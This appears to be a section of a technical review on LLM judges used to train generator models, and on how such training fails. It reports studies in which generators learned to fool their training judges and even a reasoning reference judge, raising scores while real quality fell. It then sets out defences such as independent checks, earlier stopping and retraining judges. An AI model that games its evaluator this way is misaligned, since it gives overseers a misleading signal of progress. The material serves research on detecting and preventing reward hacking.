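### Reasoning judges as trainers

Liu and colleagues, whose small Llama model outranked far more capable ones on Arena-Hard, compared ordinary judges with judges that reason before they score. They trained smaller judges on scores from a large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used the smaller judges' scores to train generators. Finally, the reference judge scored the generators' outputs on new requests.

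Generators trained with ordinary judges soon earned near-maximum scores from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalising a generator for moving too far from its starting point did not prevent it either. Rubrics written by the reference judge made the training judge agree with the reference more often, but the fall still occurred.

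With reasoning judges, the generators learned to mislead the reference judge as well. The scores it gave kept rising too, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the outputs. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to guard against this did not help.

The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge without that step, it agreed with the reference judge almost as well (0.85 compared with 0.86), but the generators trained with it fooled it and not the reference judge. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning may therefore have also copied its weaknesses, so a generator that learned to exploit one judge could exploit both.

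Raychev and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their creative-writing experiments, judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained generators to higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some partly trained reasoning judges also trained better generators than later, more accurate versions of the same judges did.

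The two studies may disagree because of their reference judges. Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasoned before scoring, while Raychev and colleagues' gave only a verdict. In each study, the judges that appeared to be better trainers worked the same way as the reference judge, which may have favoured generators that had learned to score well with a similar judge. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their test with a different reference judge, and the result was inconclusive. They also trained the two kinds of judge with different algorithms, so reasoning may not explain why one kind appeared better.

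Both studies show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will train a generator. Gupta and Joshi found only a rough relationship between the two. In one study they cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the generator worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. In another, a far more accurate answer checker raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

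### When the scores drift apart

The clearest warning sign is that the training judge's score keeps rising while an independent check levels off or falls. To check for this, a team can save the generator at regular intervals and have each version answer the same set of new requests. Both the training judge and a check that had no part in the training, such as a program, verified references or human experts, then score the answers. The scores may use different scales, so the team should compare their trends rather than their values.

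Raychev and colleagues trained a generator with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. With the reference judge, the generator's rating peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501. By that point, a generator trained by the same judge without fine-tuning had reached 542. A team that checked only the last version would have concluded that fine-tuning the judge was a mistake, when the better decision was to stop training earlier.

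Another LLM judge is a weaker check than a program or a person, especially if it supplied the training judge's examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two rising scores were misleading signs of progress. People should therefore read some of the highest-scoring outputs even when every automatic score is improving.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the judge's error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, which can show which kind of failure has occurred. If the true negative rate has fallen sharply, the generator has probably moved towards wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the rate has held steady but real performance has stalled, the cause is more likely something else, such as a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

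Once the scores diverge, the team can return to the last good version of the generator, collect the wrong answers that the judge accepted and add them to its training data. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, retraining the judge this way prevented every collapse that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other errors that the retrained judge accepted, so the team has to keep checking.

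Occasional rewards from a trusted check during training also help, but only to a limited extent. In another study, using the trusted check at every tenth step delayed training that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required the check at every second step. At that rate, the judge replaces only half of the expensive checks.

A developer can instead train the judge and the generator together, so that the judge always trains on the generator's latest attempts. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) reports that this can work but is sometimes unstable, with the generator's success at fooling the judge oscillating during training. Larger judges consistently gave better rewards, and on some tasks the judge had to be substantially larger than the generator to match the results of training with checkable answers.
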